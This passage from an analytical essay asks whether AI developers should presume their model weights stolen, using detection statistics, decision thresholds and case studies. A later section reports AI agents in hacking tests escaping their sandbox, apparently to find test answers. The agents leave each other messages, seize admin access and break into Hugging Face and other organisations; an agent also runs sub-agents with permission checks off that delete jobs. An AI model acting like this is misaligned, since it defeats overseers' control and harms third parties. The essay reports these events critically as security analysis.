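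They estimated that surveillance had only a 5–9% chance a month of detecting the virus if it was still circulating at a low level. At 7% a month, the chance of missing it 23 months in a row is about 19%. Starting from even odds, that gives a probability of about 84% that the virus had gone. Their full model gave 85% after the 23 months without a detection up to mid-2016. In July 2016, the virus turned up again in Borno, in the north-east, and genetic analysis suggested that it had been spreading undetected for a long time.

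An 85% estimate leaves room for being wrong, so this was no great failure of the method. An earlier study that Nightingale and colleagues describe did worse. Using data up to March 2015, it estimated an 84% probability that the virus had gone, and an over 99% chance of detecting a case by the end of the year if it had not. No case appeared by then. The virus was still there, although putting those figures into the formula for theft gives that a probability of about 0.2%.

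Conflict had cut off parts of Borno, and other studies blamed this for the undetected spread. The usual indicators of surveillance quality looked good almost everywhere, but the missing reports were from an area the system could not monitor properly. Theft of model weights by a capable state may be similar. If its methods evade one developer's monitoring, they may well evade the other developers' monitoring too, year after year.

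An assessor can allow for the chance that detection has failed altogether. Stone and colleagues did not know why nobody had spotted debris in the first days after the crash, so they assigned a 70% chance that the search had been ineffective for unknown reasons. Suppose the assessor gives a 50% chance that no theft of the relevant kind would ever come to light, and otherwise keeps the more favourable figure of 45%. Twenty developer-years without a known theft then reduce the belief that theft is common to 39%, instead of 15%. By August 2020, after four more years without a detected case and with a better network for testing sewage, the Nigerian model's estimate had reached 98%, and officials declared the virus eliminated. The longer period without cases was stronger evidence partly because surveillance had improved.

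Silence can reassure an assessor only up to a point while new thefts remain possible. *An evaluation of the sensitivity of acute flaccid paralysis surveillance*, a study of polio monitoring in Australia, found that confidence rises over periods without a detection only until it reaches a ceiling. The ceiling depends on the chance that the disease is newly introduced in each period, divided by the chance of detecting it. If the yearly chance of a new theft is 2% and an existing theft has a 15% chance of coming to light each year, the probability of theft for the year ahead settles at about 13%, even after many years of silence. An assessor who began at 10% would therefore raise the estimate as years passed without a detection. The real figure may be higher, since a virus that survives keeps infecting people and creating new chances of detection, while a copy of the weights on a private machine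 may never produce another clue.

The absence of a known breach is weaker evidence that a developer's weights are secure than that they have not been stolen, because nobody may have seriously tried to steal them. A record without thefts is good evidence of strong defences only if capable attackers have tried and failed. A developer that detected a state-backed intruder and can show where the intrusion stopped has therefore learned more about its defences than one that has never noticed an intruder.

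## Which mistake costs more

The better default depends on how much harm each mistake would do, as well as on the probability of theft. An assessor can plan for a theft that does not happen or fail to plan for one that does. Most people leave home without an umbrella when the chance of rain is 5%, but they would not board an aircraft with a 5% chance of crashing, because a crash is far worse than getting wet.

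### Deriving the threshold

Let F be what the developer and its customers lose through needless precaution if the assessor presumes compromise and nobody has stolen the weights. They might wait longer for a release or get a less useful model. Let M be the extra loss from a theft if the assessor presumed protection. M counts only the harm that precaution would have prevented, minus the loss the precaution itself would have caused. If a precaution that caused 1 unit of loss would have prevented 21 units of harm, M is 20.

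If the probability of theft is p, presuming compromise wastes F with probability 1 − p, so on average it costs (1 − p) × F. Presuming protection costs p × M on average. The assessor should presume compromise when the second figure is larger, which is when

p > F / (F + M)

With F = 1 and M = 20, the threshold is 1/21, or 4.8%.

Doctors use the same formula. *Derivation of No Treat-Test and Test-Treat Probability Thresholds* (Kohn, 2009) shows that a doctor should treat a patient when the probability of disease exceeds C/(B + C), where C is the harm of treating a healthy person and B is the harm of leaving a sick one untreated. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare give a version for criminal trials, credited to Kaplan. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a court should convict only when the probability of guilt is above about 91%. When a model's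 weights may have been stolen, failing to act is usually the worse mistake, so the threshold for acting is low.

*Burden of Proof*, a Yale Law Journal article, calls it absurd to apply the courtroom's fixed ratios to medicine, where the consequences vary from one treatment to the next. They also vary between AI models, so an assessor has no good reason to borrow a standard of proof from the courts and can calculate one from the formula instead. At a threshold of 4.8%, a developer that wants to lift the presumption must show with more than 95% confidence that no outsider has the weights. This is about as demanding as the standard for a criminal conviction, but only because M is 20 in this example.

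Kohn also covers a third choice, testing before deciding. An emergency investigation might cost 0.1 units, find 70% of thefts and raise a false alarm in 10% of the cases without a theft. With F and M as before, investigating has the lowest expected cost when p is between 1.4% and 11.6%. Below that range the investigation is not worth its cost, and above it the assessor should take the precautions straight away. If the investigation would find only 10% of thefts, which may be realistic when the thief is a foreign intelligence service, it is not worth its cost at any value of p. The assessor then has to choose a default on the evidence already available.

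### The same facts, two defaults

In the preceding section's example, a developer that would notice 90% of thefts and has noticed none could put the probability of theft at 1.1%. An outsider who knows only that the developer has disclosed no theft, and who thinks developers disclose half of the thefts they notice, should put it at 5.8%. The threshold of 4.8% lies between these estimates, so the developer is right to presume protection and the outsider is right to presume compromise, even though they agree about the developer's defences and how bad a theft would be.

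The outsider's conclusion is less robust than the developer's. Presuming compromise has the lower expected loss whenever M/F exceeds (1 − p)/p, which is about 16 for the outsider and 90 for the developer.

| M, if F is 1 | Threshold | Developer, at 1.1% | Outsider, at 5.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | Presume protection | Presume protection |
| 5 | 16.7% | Presume protection | Presume protection |
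| 20 | 4.8% | Presume protection | Presume compromise |
| 200 | 0.5% | Presume compromise | Presume compromise |

This assumes that both count the same losses. A developer bears most of F, because the delay and the lost sales are its own, but most of M falls on other people. Miles Brundage points out in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that if a company is hacked and the public never finds out, users and national security may suffer while the company loses nothing directly. A developer that counted only a tenth of M would use a threshold of 33%, and almost no evidence short of a known breach would make it act. The party that chooses the default should therefore count everybody's losses, including those of customers who wait longer for a useful model.

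An assessor can easily underestimate p in two ways. The first is to count only thefts that have already happened, although the assessment also covers the months in which the model will be in use. If the developer has a 5% chance of losing the weights in that time, its 1.1% becomes 6.0%, and it too should presume compromise. The second is to divide the attackers into classes and compare each with the threshold separately. In the earlier example, silence left a 1.0% chance that criminals had the weights and a 4.7% chance that an intelligence service did. Each is below the 4.8% threshold, but together they come to just under 6%. If one precaution would help against both, the assessor should use the combined figure.

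### Why the threshold moves with the model

F depends on the precaution. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data takes little extra computation. *The Open-Weight Problem*, an explainer on biological risk from The Counterfactual, describes an experiment with models of 6.9 billion weights in which filtering added less than 1% to the computation. The filtered models could still use dangerous information that someone put in the prompt, so filtering reduces the harm from a theft but doesn't eliminate it.

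Suppose filtering the training data loses 0.1 units of value, and skipping it adds 10 units to the harm from a theft. Filtering is then worthwhile whenever p, the probability of theft, is above about 1%. Cancelling the release might lose 20 units if no theft has happened and save a net 5 if one has, because the thief would still have a copy of the model. Cancelling is then worthwhile only if p is above 80%. An assessor whose estimate of p is between those thresholds can therefore presume compromise when deciding about training data and presume protection when deciding whether to cancel.

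M depends on what the model can do and who would have it. If a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, a state with its own weapons scientists would gain little from it, but a small group would gain a great deal, as would everyone else if the group passed the model on. A model that can do the work of AI researchers would be more useful to a rival state with an AI industry, for which it might be the most valuable thing a developer owns. A criminal gang has few uses for automated research and too few computers to run it at scale.

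The next table uses the same thieves and the same silence as the earlier example, with F at 1, and changes only the model. The values of M are invented.

| Model | M if criminals have it | M if an intelligence service has it | Average cost of presuming protection | Average cost of presuming compromise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps novices with weapons | 60 | 5 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| Automates AI research | 5 | 60 | 2.88 | 0.94 |

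Presumed protection is a slightly better default for the weapons model, because thefts by the people who could do the most harm with it tend to be discovered. Presumed compromise is a much better default for the research model, because the people who could do the most harm with it can keep a theft secret. So the right default can change when a developer replaces one model with another, even if the servers and guards stay the same. It can also change back as a model ages, once better ones are free to download.

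### Models that speed up AI research

Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes AI Lab Watch, argues for treating research models as special. He considers an AI that would help a company as much as making its staff ten times faster. He thinks such an AI would speed up overall progress only about threefold, because progress depends more on computing power than on labour.

A threefold speedup is still large. According to the research group Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. If a developer seven months ahead began working three times as fast, it would do eighteen months' work in the next six and end up nineteen months ahead of a rival still working at the old speed. It could use several of those months to test the model and fix the problems it found. If the rival stole the model in the first week, both would speed up, and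 the rival would catch up during any month the developer used for safety. Stein-Perlman therefore concludes that a developer whose research models are easy to steal cannot put much weight on safety without losing the race. He calls plans that stop at SL3 or SL4 very inadequate and wants companies to be able to switch to SL5 when they need it. He thinks preparing for that would take a couple of years and be prohibitively expensive to rush.

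The argument is weaker if computing power matters more than labour, because a thief with little computing power can run fewer copies of the stolen model and so gains less from it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calculates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. The argument also assumes that the leading developer would use its lead for safety. A developer that would race ahead regardless has no safety margin to lose, although the theft would still add another competitor.

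*Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing*, a short post on the Effective Altruism Forum, starts from the same fact as Stein-Perlman, that theft shortens a lead, but infers that secure weights increase the benefit of winning for a state and make losing worse for its rivals. Both sides then have more reason to hurry. The post presents this effect as plausible rather than likely. Both arguments could be true, because security may encourage states to race for the lead and then allow the winner to slow down.

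F is the larger difficulty in choosing a default. A developer that wrongly believes its rival has the model may decide it has no time for safety work, and so waste the lead it still has. That mistake could easily do more than 1 unit of harm. In the table's second row, the assessor should return to presumed protection once needless precaution does more than about 3 units of harm. The choice of precaution therefore matters. Tightening security or warning the government helps if the rival has the model and does little harm if it doesn't, but racing harder does harm if nothing was stolen.

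### Whether theft adds anything

All of this assumes that a thief gets something it could not have obtained otherwise. Many people doubt that, because open-weight models follow closely behind the best closed ones. The relevant measure is then marginal risk, the harm that theft adds to what would have happened without it.

Open-weight models trail the frontier by only a few months on most measures. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists estimates of about three months in October 2025, four months in May 2026 and six to seven months for hacking ability in October 2026. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a similar figure for hacking. The open models it tested trailed by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. NIST also reports that the safeguards of GLM-5.2, a leading Chinese open model of June 2026,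 allow it to help develop attacks on software. Criminals who can download such a model have less reason to steal a closed one.

This can change the default. Suppose the 20 units of M would build up evenly over two years, and anyone can download an equally capable model after six months. Only the first 5 units are then due to the theft, so the threshold rises to 16.7%, and the outsider, at 5.8%, should presume protection. The outsider would still presume compromise only if more than four-fifths of the harm fell within those six months.

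However, the average lag probably understates a thief's advantage. *How far behind are open models?* compared scores on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on the public ones but eight to ten on the private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. The gap also widens when the leading models improve suddenly. AISI recorded some of its largest jumps in hacking ability in April 2026, from the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and cautioned that its figures did not predict whether open models would follow. In July it tested Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, together with NIST's AI centre, CAISI. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall against an average of 76.2% for the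 top US models, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. But by December its successor had matched one closed US model within 93 days, as EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports, although it still trailed the best ones.

The estimates of the lag generally compare release dates, but a thief can take a model on the day training ends. If the developer releases the model six months later and an open equivalent arrives six months after that, the thief has a year's head start. That doubles the marginal harm in the example to 10 units, which lowers the threshold to 9.1%.

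The months by which open models lag closed ones also give defenders time to prepare. According to AISI, people with access to the best closed models can use this time to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have equally good tools. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, expresses little concern about open models, partly because closed ones are about six months ahead. Theft removes this delay by giving an attacker the model at once, so someone who tolerates open models because they come later has a reason to worry about theft.

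The lag also makes some precautions cheaper. If an equally capable open model is only six months away, defenders will soon have to patch the same software and stock the same medicines even if nobody steals the model. If three-quarters of the cost would have come anyway, F falls from 1 to 0.25, and with M at 5 the threshold is back at 4.8%. But precautions such as withholding the model from customers protect nobody from the open equivalent, so for those a short lag is a good argument for presumed protection.

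### Copying without stealing

Distillation gives rivals a second way to catch up. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a September warning from the NSA, CISA and FBI, describes it as the core of six China-based companies' strategy. The agencies say that distillation made development significantly faster and cheaper, and that Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. If this is right, a rival can buy much of a model's ability through ordinary subscriptions, and even perfect security for the weights would not prevent it.

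The accusation is disputed. When the White House made a similar one in April, the Chinese embassy called it "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns*. Some of the agencies' dates are also wrong. They say that between late 2024 and mid-2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek distilled models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to train its R1 and V3 models. But Epoch AI dates the release of GPT-5 to August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to the end of September, and R1 had come out early that year. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but the dates as written cannot be right. This is a reason to be careful with the details more than to reject the whole account, since Anthropic had made its own accusations against three of the six.

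Even if it is all true, distillation has limits. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that it lets a developer get the same results with several times less computing, which would narrow a tenfold gap but not close it. Distillation needs surprisingly little data, since about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek's R1, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. But smaller copies perform worse. On a mathematics competition where R1 scored 79.8%, a copy nearly as large scored 72.6% and the smallest scored 28.9%. Developers can also keep their best models to themselves or to chosen customers, which leaves rivals little to distil. Brundage adds that an attacker will sometimes want the actual weights, for instance when it matters which underlying model the attacker starts from.

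Distillation is also a poor way to copy the abilities of most concern in risk assessments, because a distiller learns only from the answers it receives. If the developer's filters block questions about weapons, those answers are missing from the data. The agencies' list of what Moonshot took includes software engineering and mathematics but not hacking or biology, and Kimi K3's low hacking score in the July test is consistent with that. A distiller might fill the gap by other means, since general reasoning skills carry over and dangerous material exists elsewhere. Someone who stole the weights would not need to, because the weights contain whatever the model learned.

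The agencies advise US developers to watch for unusual accounts and to slightly alter the answers they give suspected distillers, so that the copy is worse. Neither measure works against someone running the original model on their own machines. For coding and mathematics, then, distillation considerably reduces the marginal harm of theft. An assessor should deduct much less for weapons knowledge, and nothing for a model that the developer has never let outsiders use.

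### What each default rewards

So far this section has taken F and M as given. A default also changes what developers do, which changes p for the next model.

Under presumed compromise, a developer avoids F if it can show strong security. Suppose F is 1 and an upgrade that costs 0.5 units raises the developer's chance of convincing the assessor from 10% to 80%. The upgrade saves 0.7 units on average, so it is worth buying for that reason alone. If no developer can ever convince the assessor, the same upgrade saves nothing, because the developer incurs F regardless of its security. The developer might even wonder why it should keep the model closed when the assessor already treats it as published.

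Under presumed compromise, a company would still have some reasons to protect its weights, since they are its main product and a public leak would embarrass it. Brundage doubts that these reasons are strong enough. Security hurts a company mainly by slowing it down, because fewer staff can use the weights and fewer researchers see each problem. That delay matters now, when no leading company is more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor, while the harm from a breach comes later. The simplest way to preserve the incentive for security is to let developers rebut the presumption for one attacker class at a time. A company that can prove it would stop criminals then gains something from doing so, even if it could not stop a leading state.

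Presumed protection has a different fault. It gives the developer, which is best placed to detect a theft, a reason not to look for one, because finding it would end the presumption. If the chance of a theft is 10%, a developer that would notice 30% of thefts has a 3% chance of discovering one. Monitoring that caught 90% would raise this to 9% and cut the chance of an undetected theft from 7% to 1%. The public would benefit, but the developer would pay for the monitoring and triple its chance of losing the favourable default. A company could respond to this incentive without being dishonest, by putting off buying the monitoring or closing an inconclusive investigation a little early.

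Under presumed compromise, a developer that finds a breach will have more trouble proving that its security holds. But it gains nothing by not looking, because it needs records of what it looked for to make its case. Presumed protection could also remove the advantage of not looking if assessors granted the presumption only to developers that can show they would probably notice a theft. This would move part of the burden of proof to the developer and make the two defaults fairly similar.

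In an open letter of August 2026, which the programmer Simon Willison discusses on his blog, supporters of open models also warn that closed models can "be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". They use this to argue for publishing weights. It is a better argument for making developers show that they have checked for breaches, since publishing the weights gives everyone what a thief might have stolen.

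### A presumption that never ends

No developer can currently show that it would stop a top-priority operation by a leading state, and most do not say they are trying to. Critics can fairly object that a presumption of compromise by such attackers would therefore be permanent and, in practice, impossible to rebut. It would treat the most careful and most careless companies alike, and readers who saw the same warning in every risk assessment would soon ignore it.

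A warning that applied to every developer would still be true, because evidence from RAND and others indicates that a leading state could take the weights with reasonable effort. If a developer's defences do not hold and it therefore cannot prove that they do, the burden of proof is not unfair to it, and the result would be the same if others had to prove that the defences fail. The warning would apply to everyone because the whole industry is vulnerable.

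This reply depends on the evidence that the defences are weak. A developer might one day have defences that would stop a leading state but be unable to prove it, because the proof would help attackers or because nobody had worked out how to test such defences. The presumption of compromise would then be wrong, and it would harm the company that had spent the most on security. As security improves, this becomes the more likely reason for a developer's failure to prove it is protected, and assessors will need some way to distinguish it from weak defences.

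The finding may not be permanent. Brundage uses the term "security doomers" for people who think that no company can protect AI systems from sophisticated states, or that doing so would slow research too much to be worth it. He argues that weights are unusually well suited to protection. The file is large and hardly anyone needs to touch it directly, even among researchers, so engineers can limit the data leaving a data centre and require several people to approve any transfer. He compares weights to the private keys behind internet encryption, which billions of people depend on and companies routinely keep safe. Weights are somewhat harder to protect than this comparison suggests, because a key is tiny and can sit in a sealed device, while a model has to run on thousands of chips all day. Brundage also says that confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted while chips work on it, does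 not yet scale to the largest models. Several years seems a reasonable guess for how long strong protection will take, and companies will train many models in that time.

During that time, exposure would be constant, but precautions could vary by model. For a model that gives no one serious help after tampering, M is small and the finding adds only a sentence to the assessment. For a research model, M may be large enough to justify expensive precautions on every release. If five developers each incurred 1 unit of F on three models a year for four years, the total would be 60 units. A shared security programme that cost less would be worthwhile even without counting the thefts it prevented. Brundage wants governments to fund that kind of work because no single company captures the benefit.

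Competition is the hardest part of the objection to answer. A developer that bears F alone loses ground to those that do not, and may fall behind a rival with worse security. Stein-Perlman, who expects strong security to need an agreement between companies, suggests a first step that would burden companies very little. They would state what security they would consider appropriate if they had no competitors, and admit when they fell short of it. A standing finding that a model is exposed to leading states would put the same admission into every risk assessment, even for companies that would prefer not to make it.

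## How far developers' own security assessments can be trusted

People tend to believe a company that admits its security falls short, because the admission goes against the company's interests. A claim to meet a security standard is harder to assess, because outsiders seldom have anything to check it against. Such a claim is usually the first thing a developer offers in response to a presumption of compromise.

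A developer's claim that its defences would stop a criminal gang is stronger evidence if developers with weak defences rarely make the same claim. Suppose an assessor puts the chance that the defences would hold at 50%, and that developers whose defences would hold say so 95% of the time. If developers with weak defences also say so 10% of the time, the claim raises the chance to about 90%. If they say so 60% of the time, it raises the chance to only 61%. Nobody has measured the real figure, but it could be high even if no developer is lying, because developers can be mistaken about their own defences.

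Developers' assessments of their own security can go wrong in at least four ways. A developer may limit the scope to what it can already do, not know that a system has failed, have a stake in the result, or withhold the evidence others would need to find its mistakes.

### Scope drawn to fit

The insider exclusion that AI Lab Watch objected to dates from 14 May 2025, when Anthropic changed a footnote in its frontier safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The footnote had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic extended the exclusion to all insiders compromised by a state and to "sophisticated" insiders, its term for everyone with standing or temporary access to the systems that process the weights. Anthropic (2026) calls this a "minor revision" in its log of policy changes. Eight days after the change, the company announced ASL-3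 protections for its new model, Claude Opus 4.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, doubted that the change was minor. Anthropic had not explained what counted as a system that processes weights or how many people could get access to one, and he guessed that a large share of the technical staff might be able to. He shared AI Lab Watch's worry about hacked insiders. He also thought the change would weaken an internal check, because employees who care about security tend to judge it by asking how easily they could steal the weights themselves. Under the new footnote, an employee who found this easy would no longer have found a breach of the policy.

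The timing also bothered Greenblatt. If Anthropic's defences already met the old standard, it is hard to see why the company needed a lower one that week. He listed some innocent explanations, such as that Anthropic had been meeting the old standard through temporary measures that cost too much to keep up. But outsiders could not tell which explanation was true, and had to take the company's word that it had never broken its policy.

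Anthropic justified the exclusion by arguing that theft adds little to the dangers the standard was meant to address, which were amateurs making weapons and AI systems doing the work of junior researchers. Greenblatt replied that someone might steal a model for its commercial value and then let it spread to amateurs, and that a careless rival could use it to speed up its own research. He also thought that other companies had made weaker security commitments than Anthropic. The exclusion may have been reasonable for a model of that time, but an assessor who heard only that Anthropic met ASL-3 would not have known that the meaning of ASL-3 had changed the week before.

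In November 2025 the same footnote caused a second dispute. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025), Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, accused Anthropic of probably breaking its own policy. He argued that weights are no safer than the computers that hold them. Anthropic runs Claude in data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and, from that month, Microsoft, and its policy lists corporate espionage teams among the attackers that its defences should stop. According to Habryka's argument, an espionage team at one of those three companies, backed by a senior executive, could falsify the access logs, get to the machines and copy the weights from memory. Anthropic had published a paper on how to make this harder, and Habryka noted that most of the measures in it were not standard practice in data centres.

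Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of information security, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment, and that he could not discuss particular partners. Habryka asked whether this held even against an executive at a cloud company. According to Habryka, Clinton answered that the May footnote dealt with the point. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, agreed that the threat was out of scope. He took "insider" to mean anyone with authorised access, whoever employs them, and cited a US government definition. He also doubted that cloud companies had teams whose job was to steal from their partners. Habryka put the chance that any of the three companies would think an attempt worth the risk in the following year at only about 6%.

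The two sides disagreed more about whether a data-centre manager at Google counts as an Anthropic insider than about Anthropic's defences. Habryka estimated that Karnofsky's reading of the policy excluded 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas Habryka and others had understood it to exclude 50 to 100. Karnofsky did not believe that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights. Habryka answered that authorisation did not matter, because the policy's definition covers anyone with access to the machines.

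The number of excluded people matters a great deal. Suppose that each year there is a one in 10,000 chance that a thief gets the weights through a particular excluded person, by bribery, threats or a hacked account. The annual chance of losing the weights is then 1% with 100 such people and 26% with 3,000. The company could truthfully say it meets its standard in either case.

Karnofsky said he would push for clearer wording in the next version. In August 2026, Anthropic still placed sophisticated insiders out of scope in its second Risk Report, an assessment of the dangers from its own models. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's close reading on ai.rud.is, the company also gave the uneven security of its computing providers as one reason protecting weights was getting harder. That supports Habryka's starting point, though not his conclusion.

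A developer can also change the threshold for calling a model dangerous. Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons used to cover models that could "significantly help" people trying to make them. In May 2026 the company narrowed it to models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. In August it reported that its models might give such people significant help but did not meet the new threshold, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

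Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, says he has stopped taking such thresholds literally. If a model crossed one in a way that seemed harmless, he would expect the developer to rewrite the threshold or find a way around it. He would also expect a developer to act on an obviously dangerous model that had not crossed one. He accepts that developers must sometimes loosen their rules, since a rule that can never be loosened will be lax from the start, but he thinks they need much better reasons to do so when a release is waiting. An assessor can avoid this problem by choosing the attacker class first and then asking the developer for evidence about that class, whatever the developer's own standard covers.

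### Systems nobody was watching

A developer can set a fair scope for its security assessment and still be wrong about what is happening within it. In 2026 two leading developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, both disclosed failures of this kind, though none involved the theft of model weights.

Anthropic's ASL-3 protections include classifiers, filters that block answers likely to help someone build a biological weapon. From their introduction in May 2025 until April 2026, the classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to Claude and rate its answers. According to The Next Web, about 50,000 people had this access and generated some 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many vendors lacked the means to screen out even an unsophisticated attacker. Someone had applied a setting meant only for internal use, which turned off both the blocking and the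 record of what the classifiers would have flagged, so there was no sign that anything was wrong.

In February 2026, with the filters still off, Anthropic published its first Risk Report and rated the risk as very low. It had not considered the contractor platforms. In August it raised the February rating from very low to low. The actual harm was probably small. Anthropic had one of its models search the transcripts, and staff read the 62 flagged conversations that came from neither in-house teams nor deliberate testing. They found no clearly concerning misuse. But Anthropic would have published the same February rating whether the filters were on or off, so the rating was no evidence of whether they were working. The company said it now thought it more likely that it had similar problems it did not know about.

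The Risk Report also describes how contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get an API key, a credential for using a model through software. Someone outside Anthropic alerted the company in April 2026, when the route had been open for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, it had given access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models. Anthropic closed the route within 90 minutes of finding out. That response was quick, but to judge whether a developer would notice a theft, an assessor should look at how long the route was open before Anthropic learned of it.

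In another case, Anthropic was not logging an employee's AI use when the employee gave an agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, a job on computers with very sensitive resources. That agent started other agents with permission checks off, and one of them deleted a large number of computing jobs. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic found out because of the deletion. The company thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but, like the lab that lost a month of logs, cannot confirm this without a record.

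Even where Anthropic monitors, it may read only a sample. Its more thorough monitor covers 0.2% of requests in one category of internal traffic. If that category contained a hundred suspicious requests, the monitor would have about an 18% chance of covering at least one.

OpenAI's failure was more dramatic because it led to the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. The company was testing its models' hacking ability in an environment it believed was sealed off from the internet. Agents got out, apparently to find the answers to the test, and ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. OpenAI later published a technical report on the incident, which lets readers compare what the company saw with what it did.

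| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI saw | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team noticed agents leaving messages for one another in a shared software store, and reaching the internet without permission | The significance was not apparent to the leaders responsible for incidents |
| 27 June | A security tool detected agents scanning the internal network | On-call staff traced this to a test and advised that the test could continue |
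| 5 July | The software store had crashed, and investigators found that agents had taken administrator control of it | Took it offline, fixed the known flaws and resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led investigators to stolen Hugging Face credentials | Contacted Hugging Face, worked out that the intruder was its own models, and stopped the tests |

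OpenAI's own models broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, yet on 17 July OpenAI was asking Hugging Face whether its data was safe. In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. This was true of what the agents had done on OpenAI's network, but Hugging Face had already detected the intrusion, stopped it and told the public. OpenAI linked the two by comparing evidence with Hugging Face.

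OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, it could have responded faster to some early signals. Hindsight is a reasonable excuse for missing a vague alert, because security teams see many odd alerts and most lead nowhere. But the investigators on 5 July had found a serious compromise and fixed what they could see of it. Anyone assessing security on the day the tests resumed would honestly have described the problem as solved, yet agents had found another way out by 9 July.

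The agents also attacked OpenAI's own systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they gained administrator access to part of its cloud infrastructure and could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security monitoring tool. This does not show that they could have taken model weights, which a developer should guard more closely than a research network. They also started from inside, unlike an ordinary thief. But the agents made little effort to avoid detection, and a spy with the same access would have tried harder.

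OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases in its own tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and within a day found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations. The models were supposed to have no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the security firm that built the tests, had left a connection open. The earliest incident dated from April. Neither Anthropic, Irregular, nor the two victims that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed the break-ins.

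The search also missed a further set of tests with internet access and a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic found them in August, about seven months after the break-in, while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious (Anthropic, 2026).

Anthropic already had the evidence in its own logs but had no reason to read them until July 2026, after a competitor had admitted to something similar. This is an uncomfortable precedent for weight theft, where a developer might never have a reason to look.

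These cases probably make developers look worse at detecting weight theft than they are. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that the security drive it had begun in April overlooked tests, especially those run by outside partners. The drive did cover model weights. Anthropic reduced the number of accounts with standing access to the systems that hold them and set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. Both steps should make theft harder, but they also indicate that for most of the year after Anthropic announced its ASL-3 protections, more accounts had standing access and some clusters did not block all outgoing traffic by default.

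### An interest in the answer

Microsoft, whose guidance tells other companies to assume breach, could not explain a 2023 breach of its own systems. The fullest account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government body that investigated major hacks. A group called Storm-0558, which investigators link to China, read the email of more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, at 22 organisations. It used a stolen signing key, a secret code that Microsoft's systems use to confirm a user's identity. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and had meant to retire it in March 2021.

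On 15 June 2023, security staff at the US State Department, a Microsoft customer, noticed something odd in how someone was reading the department's email. The next day, an alert they had written themselves went off. They could write it only because the department paid for a premium service that included the necessary log. Microsoft at first assumed an ordinary case of stolen passwords or infected computers, and took ten days to discover that someone was forging logins with Microsoft's own key.

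On 6 September 2023, Microsoft published its explanation in a post, which Nodar (2023) quotes in *How a Chinese threat actor got a Microsoft signing key*. According to the post, a crash in April 2021 had left a copy of the key in a file that should not have contained it, and Microsoft had since corrected the fault. In November, Microsoft told the board that the post was inaccurate, but did not correct it until 12 March 2024, after the board had asked repeatedly whether it would. When the board finished its review, Microsoft still did not know how or when Storm-0558 had obtained the key.

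A company in this position has an interest in finding a cause, because otherwise it can't tell customers that it has closed the gap and has to admit that the thief might be able to do it again. The board called the post inaccurate but did not call it dishonest, and said that Microsoft had cooperated fully. Microsoft had also pursued 46 separate hypotheses, some of them far-fetched, which suggests that it wasn't looking for an excuse to stop. Its interest in finding a cause seems instead to have made it too ready to accept a plausible answer and too slow to withdraw it.

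The case also weakens one of Brundage's reasons for optimism, his comparison of model weights to the private keys that companies routinely keep safe. Microsoft was better equipped to protect a key than almost anyone, yet Storm-0558 stole one without Microsoft noticing. The theft came to light only because the group used the key against Microsoft's customers. Someone who stole a model could use it without targeting the developer's customers.

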